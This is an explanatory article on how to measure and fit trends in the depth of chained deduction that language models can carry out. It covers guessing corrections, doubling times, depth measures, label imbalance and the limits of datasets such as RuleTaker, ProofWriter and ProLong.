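# Measuring growth in AI reasoning depth: depth limits, saturation, changing tests and contamination

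## What a reasoning-depth trend is and how it is fitted

A reasoning-depth trend describes how many chained steps of deduction successive language models can carry out reliably, and how fast that number grows from one generation to the next. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Deduction is reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Depth is an attractive measure because proofs can always be made longer, while a percentage score cannot rise above 100%.

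The method for fitting a reasoning-depth trend comes largely from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues, most of them at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They rated software tasks by how long they take a skilled human. They then estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, which they call its time horizon, and plotted the horizons against release dates. A reasoning-depth trend measures tasks in proof steps instead of hours, with most of the calculation unchanged.

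### Deduction and proof depth

Suppose a model reads the fact that a lamp is brass and three rules: brass things are heavy, heavy things go on the bottom shelf, and things on the bottom shelf get dusty. The question "Does the lamp get dusty?" has a proof depth of 3 because answering it takes three rule applications, each using the result of the one before. The lamp is heavy, so it goes on the bottom shelf, so it gets dusty. "Is the lamp heavy?" has depth 1, and "Is the lamp brass?" has depth 0 because the text states the answer.

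More exactly, proof depth is the number of rule applications on the longest branch of the proof. If only *old* things on the bottom shelf get dusty, and another rule makes all brass things old, the proof applies four rules, but its longest branch still has three, so the depth stays at 3. If there were also a rule that brass things get dusty, the lamp question would also have a one-step proof. The depth would then drop to 1, because the shallowest proof counts. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, used this convention for RuleTaker, an early test of this kind. Other measures of depth include lookahead, which counts the rounds of search needed to find the right next step.

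RuleTaker's questions come from a procedural generator, a program that makes new questions with known answers at a chosen difficulty. It draws up to 16 facts and nine rules at random, derives everything that follows from them, picks conclusions at each depth and turns the result into simple English. Half the answers are "true" and half "false", so guessing alone would give 50% accuracy, which is called the chance level.

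### Written reasoning

A model's depth also depends on whether it may write anything down before it answers. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token gets a fixed amount of computation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limits how many dependent steps a model can complete while producing one token. A model can get around the limit by writing down partial results and reading them back, which lets it take more steps on harder problems. This intermediate text is called written reasoning, or chain of thought.

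At first, models wrote out their reasoning only when users asked. Reasoning models do so unprompted, after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the model earns a reward for correct ones. Written reasoning can make a very large difference. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four steps, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100. Both models are now well behind the frontier, and keeping a total is not deduction. Still, a trend that mixed direct answers with written reasoning would mostly reflect when models began to write out their reasoning.

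### From accuracy to reliable depth

The first stage of the fit takes one model at a time. The tester puts many questions to it at each depth, records the share it gets right, and fits a falling curve:

P(d) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + (d/d50)^b)

Here P(d) is accuracy at depth d, g is the chance level and b sets how steeply accuracy falls. The formula gives 100% at depth 0 and approaches g as d grows. At d50, accuracy is halfway between 100% and g, which is 75% on a true/false test.

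Take a true/false test and a model with d50 = 8 and b = 3. The curve gives 94% at depth 4, 75% at depth 8 and 56% at depth 16. The last figure sounds like a model that still solves more than half the questions, but nearly all of it is luck. If a model solves a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is P = k + (1 − k)g, and so

k = (P − g) / (1 − g)

This correction for guessing turns the three scores into 89%, 50% and 11%. Reliable depth is the depth at which corrected accuracy falls to a stated level. At the 50% level it is d50, and at the 80% level it is d50 × (1/4)^(1/b), or about 5 steps here.

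The correction can change the results substantially. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) introduces a test called ProLong, with 200 questions at every even depth from 0 to 22. Each question gives the model a small program in the logic language Prolog and a statement to judge as provable or unprovable. Four open-weight models averaged 98% at depth 4, 90% at depth 6, 84% at depth 8 and 70% at depth 10. After correction, these scores become 96%, 79%, 69% and 40%. Linear interpolation between the corrected scores gives a 50% reliable depth of about 9.3 and an 80% reliable depth just under 6. Without the correction, the 80% reliable depth would be 8.6. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models tested, scored 67% at depth 20, or 34% after correction, so its d50 is below 20. All eight models came out between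 February and April 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

The correction requires a test with equal numbers of provable and unprovable statements, because models that can no longer follow the reasoning do not guess at random. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements and correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. Its accuracy over the whole set was therefore close to 50%, as the formula assumes, but a test with only the unprovable statements would have made its reasoning look excellent. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements at the same depth, but in its reasoning summaries it identified the fact that was actually missing in only 34 of those cases.

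Accuracy can drop below chance, which the curve does not allow for. A model that Clark and colleagues trained only on depth-0 questions scored 11% at depth 5. Presumably it had learned to look facts up, and so answered "false" to anything the text did not state outright.

Kwa and colleagues fitted this formula to software tasks, with the chance level g set to zero and task length in place of depth. Leaving out the chance level does little harm there because programming tasks are hard to pass by guessing, but it would ruin the fit on true/false questions.

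### A simpler model: independent steps

The curve above describes how accuracy falls without explaining it. The simplest explanation is that every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that one mistake spoils the answer. Accuracy without guessing is then p^d, and setting it equal to one half gives

d50 = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a ten-step proof about 90% of the time, and its d50 is 69.

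| Accuracy per step (p) | 50% reliable depth | 80% reliable depth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 13.5 | 4.4 |
| 98% | 34 | 11 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |

Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the reliable depth. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% would be hard to notice on a test of single steps, yet it adds almost 70 steps to d50. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that scores on short tasks can give the false impression that progress is slowing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) applies the same reasoning to trends, concluding that if the error per step falls exponentially over time, the length of task a model can handle grows exponentially.

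Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the simple model fit METR's software data roughly as well as the S-shaped curve did, with one parameter instead of two. Under the simple model, the 80% depth is always 0.32 times the 50% depth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data Ord used, the measured ratio was 0.25, and the difference is within the noise.

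The ProLong averages fit much less well. Their ratio is about 0.63, so accuracy holds up for longer than it would if the steps were independent, then drops faster. One likely reason is that the number of rules needed grows faster than depth. ProLong's proofs branch and use every rule in the program, and the median program has 9 rules at depth 4 and 95 at depth 10. Deeper problems also have more text to read, so the decline is not due to depth alone.

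The assumption of a constant p is also doubtful. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as their task went on, partly because models made more errors after seeing their own earlier mistakes, although reasoning models largely avoided this. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), by contrast, reports that when models checked finished proofs, accuracy held steady or fell more gently with length than compounding errors would imply. It seems best to treat p^d as a baseline and use the two-parameter curve for the fit.

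### From reliable depth to a doubling time

The second stage puts the models in order of release and fits a straight line to the logarithm of reliable depth:

log2(d50) = a + c × (release date)

The slope c is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/c. Suppose one model has a reliable depth of 6 and another, released 18 months later, has 15. Depth has grown 2.5-fold, or 1.32 doublings, so the doubling time is 18/1.32 = 13.6 months. With more than two models, the line will not pass through every point, so it is fitted by least squares.

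The first stage does not use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that nothing in the estimation of METR's horizons forces them to grow exponentially, so the exponential growth in METR's plot is an empirical finding. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days for models from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, and at 204 days when they used the 80% level. They added that the trend may have accelerated since 2024. In METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that capabilities relevant to AI research are still improving fast and are getting harder to measure.

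Comparing these figures with a doubling time for proof depth means little without the steepness b of each curve. In the S-shaped curve, the odds that a model solves a question of depth d, ignoring guesses, are (d50/d)^b. If those odds double every four months at every depth, d50 doubles every 4b months. METR's 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, which implies a b of 1 or a little less. The ProLong averages imply a b of about 3. The same improvement in odds would therefore give a doubling time of about four months on the software tasks and twelve on the proofs. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of AI on labour-market tasks, measures progress mainly by the change in success rates and notes that doubling times depend on the slope of the curve.

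A doubling also doesn't have to mean the same increase in difficulty all along the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute software tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. A tester would have to check whether proof depth also has ranges where a doubling adds little difficulty.

### What the fit needs

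The procedure works only if the test has questions on both sides of the point where accuracy falls, and many tests do not. A test's depth limit is the depth of the deepest question it contains or its generator can make. For RuleTaker, that limit is 5. The four models that averaged a d50 of about 9 on ProLong still scored 98% at depth 4. A five-step test would have shown only the flat top of their curve, and their reliable depth would be right-censored, meaning known only to be above some value.

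A test is saturated when the best models score near the maximum and can no longer be told apart. The fit then has too few failures to locate d50. METR ran into this problem with software tasks in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

All the models also have to take the same test in the same way. In *Examining the Emergence of Deductive Reasoning in Generative Language Models*, Belcak, Lanzendörfer and Wattenhofer (2023) gave RuleTaker questions to GPT-3.5, which had to answer in a single token. It scored 76% at depth 0 and 67% at depth 1. After correction, these scores were 53% and 34%, so its d50 was below 1. Nobody can say how much of the gap between this and the 9.3 from ProLong is growth in depth, because the ProLong models could write out their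 reasoning and their questions were in Prolog instead of English. Changing tests can distort a trend even when the method stays fixed. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks, and about 70 days on another well-known set of programming problems.

Finally, no model should have trained on the questions. If a test's questions or close variants of them appear in the training data, which is called contamination, a model can recall answers it could not have derived, and this inflates its reliable depth. Contamination can also steepen the trend, since newer models have had more opportunity to train on an old test. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave possible contamination and the shallowness of existing tests as reasons for building a generator that can produce unlimited new questions at any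 depth. New questions rule out memorised answers, though a model may still have trained on other questions from the same generator.

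## Choosing a measure of depth and separating it from other kinds of difficulty

Two models can each have a reliable depth of 9 on different tests without being equally good at reasoning, because datasets count depth in different ways. Deeper questions also tend to have longer texts and more rules, which make them harder even apart from their depth. To track a trend in depth, a tester has to use the same measure of depth for every model and keep other sources of difficulty as constant as possible.

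### One question under four measures

Suppose a text states P and gives nine rules, written here as arrows, so that P → A means "if P, then A":

- P → A → B → C → G
- A → D → E → F → G
- P → X

The question is whether G is true. G has two proofs. One goes through B and C and uses four rules after P, and the other goes through D, E and F and uses five. X is a dead end.

| Measure | What it counts | Value for G |
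|---|---|---|
| Proof depth | Rule applications on the longest branch of the shallowest proof | 4 |
| Longest path in a supplied proof | Rule applications on the longest branch of whichever proof comes with the question | 4 or 5 |
| Lookahead | Rounds of search that it takes to find the right first step | 2 |
| Mandatory steps | Rule applications that every proof contains | 1 |

Papers often report the number of "hops", which usually equals proof depth. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes ProofWriter, the successor to RuleTaker, as needing up to five hops, and its search method counts one hop for each rule along a branch. In work on knowledge graphs, though, a hop is a link between two database entries and need not involve a rule.

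*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* measures depth as the length of the longest path in a finished proof. Its proofs come from Vampire, an automated theorem prover that may not find the shallowest proof. If Vampire's proof went through D, E and F, the question about G would have a depth of 5. This measure makes sense when a model checks a proof it is given, but a question has no fixed depth in this sense when the model writes its own proof.

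Lookahead comes from research on how language models search graphs, and Rameshkumar and colleagues use it as their main measure. It counts the rounds of breadth-first search, which explores outward from the start one layer at a time, until only one first step can still lead to the goal. Starting from P, round one reaches A and X. Round two reaches B and D from A, and nothing from X. Any route to G must now go through A, so the search stops with a lookahead of 2, though G is still two rules away. Without the rule P → X, A would be the only possible first step and the lookahead would be 1. A single chain of rules has a lookahead of 1 whatever its length, even if it has 1,000 rules and therefore a proof depth of 1,000.

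The better measure depends on the task. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) uses lookahead for models that have to name the next proof step without any written reasoning. That seems right, since the model has to do the whole search before it answers. But a model that has to reach the end of a 1,000-rule chain needs 1,000 correct steps, however obvious each one is, and Rameshkumar and colleagues found that reasoning models also fail on long enough chains. Proof depth is the natural choice for a trend in how many steps models can chain together, with lookahead reported beside it.

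Graph size is a poor substitute for either. The hard questions in NLGraph, a test of graph reasoning, use graphs with at least 26 nodes, but Rameshkumar and colleagues calculate that the average lookahead of these questions is at most about 1.8.

### Planted proofs and shortcuts

Deep questions are rare in random rule sets. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that their number falls exponentially with depth, even when every rule set has the same size. Generators can still produce deep questions by planting a proof. They build one of the desired depth, state its starting points as premises and add some irrelevant material. A planted five-step proof shows that five steps are enough to answer the question, but the premises may also allow a shorter proof.

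Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, checked how often this happens. In ProofWriter, questions labelled depth 5 have a shallowest proof of depth 5, and on average 4.7 steps are mandatory. In FLD×2, a collection of synthetic deduction problems, questions labelled depth 5 average a shallowest proof depth of 2.4 and only 2.1 mandatory steps. (These figures leave out the third or so of depth-5 questions that the audit's inference rules could not derive.) A model with a reliable depth of 5 by FLD×2's labels may therefore be chaining only two or three steps.

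The number of mandatory steps can't replace proof depth, however. A question with two ten-step proofs that share no steps has no mandatory steps, but it still takes ten steps to answer.

All these counts also depend on which inferences count as one step. In a chain of five rules, from a to b and so on up to f, all five steps are mandatory if a solver may only apply a rule to something it has already established. If the solver may also merge two rules into one, so that "if a, then b" and "if b, then c" become "if a, then c", Juran and colleagues count 42 minimal proofs of the same conclusion, with no step common to all of them. Merging also reduces proof depth, because the solver can merge neighbouring rules in pairs, then merge the results, and so on. A chain of 1,000 rules then has a proof depth of 10. A dataset's depth is therefore meaningful only relative to a stated set of inference rules,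 and a tester has to keep that set the same along the whole trend.

### When depth gives away the answer

RuleTaker assigns a depth even to statements that have no proof, based on how far a search for a proof gets before it fails. Clark and colleagues use the depth of the shallowest branch that fails, or the greatest of these depths if there are several failed proofs. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) describes the same numbers as the depth of the deepest search that fails. Both descriptions define a different quantity from proof depth, and putting the two on one axis causes problems.

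About half of RuleTaker's unprovable statements are not the conclusion of any rule, so the search for a proof ends at once and they have depth 0. Very few unprovable statements have depth 4 or 5. Clark and colleagues list the number of test questions at each depth, and Tafjord and colleagues report that about 2,000 per depth are provable. Subtracting the provable questions from the total gives the number of unprovable ones, which we used to estimate the shares in the table. The last column shows the scores of the model that Clark and colleagues trained only on depth-0 questions.

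| Depth | Questions | Unprovable (estimate) | Accuracy of the depth-0 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,299 | 68% | 100% |
| 1 | 4,434 | 55% | 58% |
| 2 | 2,915 | 31% | 34% |
| 3 | 2,396 | 17% | 20% |
| 4 | 2,134 | 6% | 10% |
| 5 | 2,003 | about 0% | 11% |

From depth 1 on, the two percentages fall almost together. RuleTaker counts every statement without a proof as false, so looking facts up gives the right answer on unprovable questions and the wrong one on provable questions. The model's scores mostly reflect the mix of questions, even though they look like a reasoning ability that fades with depth.

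In RuleTaker, half of the unprovable questions are negated so that their correct answer is "true", which keeps a model from gaining by always giving the same answer. ProofWriter's open-world version is more vulnerable to this strategy because unprovable statements have their own label, "Unknown". If a tester sorted its questions by failing-search depth and the share of unprovable questions at each depth matched RuleTaker's, a model that always answered "Unknown" would score about 68% at depth 0 and close to 0% at depth 5, so no single chance level g would fit the whole curve.

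The simplest fix is to balance the labels within each depth. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses 360 ProofWriter questions, with 20 "True", 20 "False" and 20 "Uncertain" at each depth from 0 to 5, so guessing scores one third at every depth. With only 60 questions per depth, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about ±13 percentage points, so measuring a trend would need a larger sample. Tafjord and colleagues instead report unprovable questions in a separate row with no depth assigned, and Kazemi and colleagues give results both with and without them.

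If the questions are already fixed, a tester can use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each label. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) studies how models perform on proofs longer than those in their training data. In one of its tasks, the answers are overwhelmingly "true" for the training questions and mostly "false" for the longer test questions. Using balanced accuracy substantially changed the size of the differences the paper had found, but not their direction.

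Balanced labels don't stop a model from favouring one answer, and the favoured answer can change with depth. In *BoardgameQA* (2023), one tuned model correctly answered "unknown" to 268 questions at depth 1 but only 2 at depth 2, because it had started to produce proofs where none existed. Recent models tend to make the opposite error, answering "unknown" when a proof exists.

Juran and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, problems in which every planted step is mandatory. At low reasoning effort and with 13 or more steps, it got 10% right on problems where the answer was "follows" or "contradicts", far below the one third expected from guessing. In almost all of its errors, it answered "neutral". On problems where "neutral" was correct, the tested models scored at least 97%. Averaging accuracy over the three labels therefore gives about 39%, close to chance. Both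 figures are correct, but only the 39% belongs in a fit with the guessing rate g set to one third. It's best to publish the accuracy for each label at each depth as well.

### How ProLong works

Al-Negheimish and colleagues avoided both shortcuts and label imbalance in ProLong, the Prolog test whose scores were the example for reliable depth. Each program contains only one proof of its target statement and comes with one provable and one unprovable question.

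ProLong's generator works backwards from the statement to prove, such as p(o1, o2), which says that relation p holds between two objects. It writes a rule with that relation as its conclusion and a random number of conditions, usually about two. One condition gets a proof exactly one level shallower, and the others get proofs of random depth up to that level. The generator repeats this for every condition and adds a fact when the depth runs out. Because every relation has only one rule, a solver never has to choose between rules or backtrack, so ProLong tests long derivations much more than search.

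To make the unprovable question, the generator copies the facts for a different set of objects and alters one fact, which breaks the proof. Both questions use the same program, so the label can't be inferred from the program alone. An ordinary Prolog interpreter runs even the largest program in about half a second.

The eight models were all released by April 2026 and have since been superseded. Three were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and the other five were open-weight: Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-27B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. All eight were nearly perfect on shallow questions, and most were close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 through depth 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and declined at depths 20 and 22.

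The models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 answered "unprovable" more often beyond depth 10, and by depths 16 to 18 they gave that answer to the great majority of questions. GPT-5.5 had the same bias, but more mildly. The Qwen3.5 models mostly failed by reaching their limit of 82,000 output tokens, even on some depth-10 questions, where the program itself takes up only about 2,500. Part of their decline is therefore due to the token budget, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues accept that a larger budget might raise scores on deep questions.

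That explanation works less well for the models that drifted, because they can hardly have written out the whole proof. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth, although 64,000 were available. The median program at depth 22 has about 2,400 rules, which leaves about eight tokens per rule.

### Depth, length of text and number of steps

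The median length of ProLong's programs rises from 133 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22, and the correlation between depth and text length is 0.97. Scores that fall with depth could therefore mean that models lose track of long proofs or that they handle long texts badly.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues first tried to separate length from depth statistically, with a regression that predicts correct answers from both. For four of the models, length had a coefficient of −1.48 and depth had one of −0.15, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that depth hardly matters, because length and depth are so closely correlated that the regression has almost no cases in which to separate their effects. Small amounts of noise then determine which variable gets the larger coefficient.

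So they changed the questions. They made 50 new programs of depth 10 and asked about statements at different levels of each program, from facts at depth 0 up to the full ten-level proof. That gave 600 questions in which depth varies while the text stays the same. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-27B and the two Qwen3.5 models averaged as follows:

| Depth | Original programs: median tokens | Original programs: accuracy | Shared programs (about 2,600 tokens): accuracy |
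|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

Both effects were now significant. An increase of one standard deviation in depth multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.70 (coefficient −0.36), and an increase of one standard deviation in log length multiplied them by about 0.58 (coefficient −0.54).

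On the shared programs, this lowers the 50% reliable depth of these four models from about 9.3 to about 7.7. They have no 80% reliable depth, because after correction for guessing they score only 71% at depth 0. A curve that starts at 100% can't describe such data, so the fit would need an extra parameter for accuracy at depth 0.

The shared-program test is limited to four open-weight models and covers nothing beyond depth 10, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 only begin to struggle. It also introduces a new difference between shallow and deep questions, because a depth-10 proof uses the whole program, while most of the text is irrelevant to a depth-2 statement.

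*GraphNIAH* (2026) shows that testers can hold length steady at greater depths too. It has 100 questions at each of the depths 4, 8, 16 and 32, with about 170,000 tokens of input per question and balanced answers at each depth. Scores from such a design measure reasoning over very long texts, so the depths at which a model is reliable won't match those measured on short texts.

The number of steps is harder to separate from depth. ProLong's proofs branch, and at depth 22 a typical one takes about 2,400 rules. The problems of Juran and colleagues have only 1 to 20 mandatory steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved every one that had a proof or a refutation, even at low reasoning effort, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the same series, was near chance on ProLong at depth 22. These results need not conflict, because the closer match in number of steps is ProLong at depth 6, where proofs reach 23 rules and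 the four open-weight models still averaged 90%.

A tester could separate depth from the total number of steps by making proofs that don't branch, or by holding that total constant and varying only how the steps are arranged. At the least, anyone reporting a trend should give both the depth and the total. Going from depth 10 to depth 20 on ProLong raises the median number of rules about nineteenfold, from 95 to 1,820, while on a plain chain it only doubles the number of steps.

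### Breadth, irrelevant text and wording

Breadth can mean the number of conditions in each rule, which makes a proof branch, or the number of options at a choice point, which makes a search harder. Huang and colleagues varied the number of options while training a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on problems of gradually increasing lookahead. With the same amount of computation, the model reached a lookahead of 128 when the deepest problems had two branches, 72 with three and 64 with four. The wider problems also used more distinct made-up words, so breadth doesn't account for all of the difference. Breadth also changes the chance level. If the task is to pick the next step, guessing succeeds half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four.

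Datasets also differ in how much irrelevant text, or filler, they contain. Juran and colleagues found that 85–90% of the facts in ProofWriter's texts play no part in the proof. A model might do worse on ProofWriter than on a test of the same depth with less filler simply because it has more to sift through. As depth rises, a generator can keep total length fixed by adding less filler, or keep the amount of filler fixed and let length rise, but it can't do both. The practical answer is to vary length and filler separately at a few depths and measure how much each matters. Juran and colleagues did something close to this with the problems in which every step is mandatory. For gpt-oss-120b at high effort, the number of mandatory steps and the number of premises had almost equal effects, much as depth and length did in the shared ProLong programs.

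Wording alone can outweigh all of this. Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the words replaced. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the two have identical structure, yet models released before o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, dropped from as much as 62.6% on the original to under 5% on the reworded version. The effect was smaller in FLD×2, which often uses "something that..." for "everything that...". Changing that one word raised accuracy on the affected problems by 7 points for gpt-oss-120b and 5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though both gains are borderline given the sample of 161. A series that changed its phrasing between model generations could therefore show a jump in depth unrelated to reasoning.

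### Logical expressiveness

Some questions with deep proofs are easy for a computer. Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, point out that RuleTaker covers only the easiest kind of deduction, which a simple procedure can solve by applying one rule after another, in time proportional to the size of the problem. They built harder questions from satisfiability problems, where the task is to decide whether all the rules in a set can be true together. Solving one may require making an assumption, following its consequences and backtracking if they conflict. Such a problem can be very hard without containing a long chain of deductions, so proof depth is a poor measure of its difficulty.

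How hard a question is depends partly on its expressiveness, meaning which logical operations its rules may use. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScaleLogic, a question generator that sets depth and expressiveness separately. It has five levels of expressiveness. The lowest has only "if-then" rules, and the others add "and", "not", "or" and finally "for all", one at a time.

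Each question offers four candidate conclusions, and the model has to find the one that follows from the premises. The generator builds a proof tree of the same depth for each candidate, using new terms at every step to prevent shortcuts, and then breaks three of the trees by removing or altering one premise in each. Chance accuracy is 25% at every depth and level of expressiveness. The wrong candidates take about as much work to examine as the right one, so a model can't just pick the conclusion with the longest chain.

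Wang and colleagues used ScaleLogic for training. They took Qwen3-4B in its non-reasoning mode and counted how many steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards it needed to reach 90% accuracy on problems up to depth D. Over the depths they tried, the number of training steps T followed a power law:

T = a × D^γ

The exponent γ was 1.05 with "if-then" rules only, 1.67 after adding "and", 1.77 after adding "not", and 2.60 with all five operations. Doubling the depth doubled the training cost in the simplest logic and multiplied it by six in the richest. Some of the increase in γ may come from the number of steps, since "and" makes proofs branch, but Wang and colleagues report that the order of the five levels stayed the same when they checked for such confounders.

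Because the exponents differ, no fixed ratio converts depth in one logic to depth in another. By the formula, the depth a model can reach grows as T^(1/γ). If progress in AI acted like a doubling of training effort every six months, reachable depth would double about every 6 months with "if-then" rules and about every 16 months with the full logic. This is only an illustration, since the exponents describe the training of one small model, not the differences between model generations. Still, a reported doubling time should specify the logic used, and a tester who moves to a richer logic halfway through a series should expect the trend to bend even if progress hasn't changed.

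## Finding the depth limit of an existing dataset

A test can measure reliable depth only up to its depth limit, so a tester needs to know that limit before fitting a curve. Finding it can take some work. A dataset's questions may be much shallower than the texts they are about, its "depth" may count something other than reasoning depth, and its generator may be unable to go deeper than the published questions. RuleTaker and ProofWriter are good first examples because their papers describe step by step how their questions were generated.

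### How RuleTaker's generator works

Clark and colleagues call a set of facts and rules a theory. Their generator makes each theory by picking a small vocabulary, for instance four people and seven attributes such as "young" and "rough", and combining it at random into facts and rules. Half of the theories use only attributes, and the other half also use relations such as "chases" and "eats".

The generator then works out everything that follows from the facts and rules by applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating until a round produces nothing new. The download page for ProofWriter (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) has an example with seven facts and three rules. One fact is that the cow is big. Under one rule, big things chase the dog, and under another, the cow sees the rabbit if it chases the dog. Round one adds that the cow chases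 the dog, round two adds that the cow sees the rabbit, and round three adds nothing. A statement's proof depth is the round in which it first appears, so these two conclusions have depths 1 and 2.

To make questions up to depth D, the generator discards any theory without a conclusion at least that deep and starts again. From each theory it keeps, it takes one true statement at each depth from 0 to D, makes one false statement per depth by negating a conclusion of that depth, and adds an equal number of questions about statements that have no proof. That gives up to 4(D + 1) questions per theory, or 24 when D is 5.

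Clark and colleagues did this for D = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, producing five datasets of 100,000 questions each. They chose the limit of 5, but the small vocabulary would soon have limited any increase. In a theory with only attributes and no negation, every step of a proof must give the same person a new attribute. With seven attributes, at least one of which must be a stated fact, no proof can be deeper than 6, however many rules there are.

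### ProofWriter's deeper theories

ProofWriter uses the same kind of theory in two versions. Like RuleTaker, the closed-world version treats any statement that can't be proved as false. The open-world version labels such statements "Unknown" and treats a statement as false only if its negation can be proved, so facts and rules may be negative ("the lion is not big"). Both versions come in five sets, D0, D1, D2, D3 and D5, each named after the depth of its deepest questions.

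Tafjord and colleagues also list every conclusion that follows from each theory, whether or not a question asks about it. The figures for the closed-world version show that the theories go deeper than the questions:

| Set | Deepest question | Theories | Average conclusions per theory | Deepest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 0 | 27,020 | 1.0 | 8 |
| D1 | 1 | 12,965 | 1.9 | 6 |
| D2 | 2 | 9,138 | 3.3 | 5 |
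| D3 | 3 | 7,067 | 5.1 | 7 |
| D5 | 5 | 4,935 | 9.8 | 10 |

Even D0, whose questions only require looking up a fact, has a theory with a conclusion eight steps deep. Since the release includes the proofs of all these conclusions, a tester could write new questions at depths 6 to 10 without generating new theories. However, the table gives only the deepest case in each set, and depths 9 and 10 may have too few conclusions to measure anything.

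### Scores in 2020

The five-step limit already gave little room in the year RuleTaker appeared. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, meaning that they trained it further on examples of the task. After training on the deepest set, it scored 99.2% on that set's test questions. They also tested models trained on the shallower sets:

| Deepest training question | Accuracy at depth 3 | Accuracy at depth 4 | Accuracy at depth 5 |
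|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 11.4% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 43.4% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The model trained to depth 3 could evidently go at least two steps beyond its training, but this test can't show how much further. The model trained to depth 2 scored 37.2%, which is below chance for the same reason as the depth-0 model's earlier scores. Almost every depth-5 question has a proof, so "false" is the wrong default. The 37.2% is therefore probably close to the share of questions the model could really solve, and correcting it for guessing would be a mistake.

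High scores on the test didn't always carry over to other theories. Clark and colleagues wrote rules about electrical circuits by hand, and on the largest set, the model trained to depth 5 scored 76.7% while the one trained to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Most of the errors were on a kind of question that the generator very rarely produces. Even when a tester knows a dataset's depth limit, a model's scores on it may not measure five-step reasoning in general.

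### Answers and proofs

A test can distinguish between models for longer if it requires a proof as well as an answer. Tafjord and colleagues compared their ProofWriter model with an earlier system, PRover. A proof counted as correct only if it exactly matched one of the valid proofs.

| Depth | PRover: answers | ProofWriter: answers | PRover: proofs | ProofWriter: proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
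| 1 | 99.0% | 99.1% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 84.8% | 97.3% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 80.5% | 94.4% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 65.1% | 86.4% |

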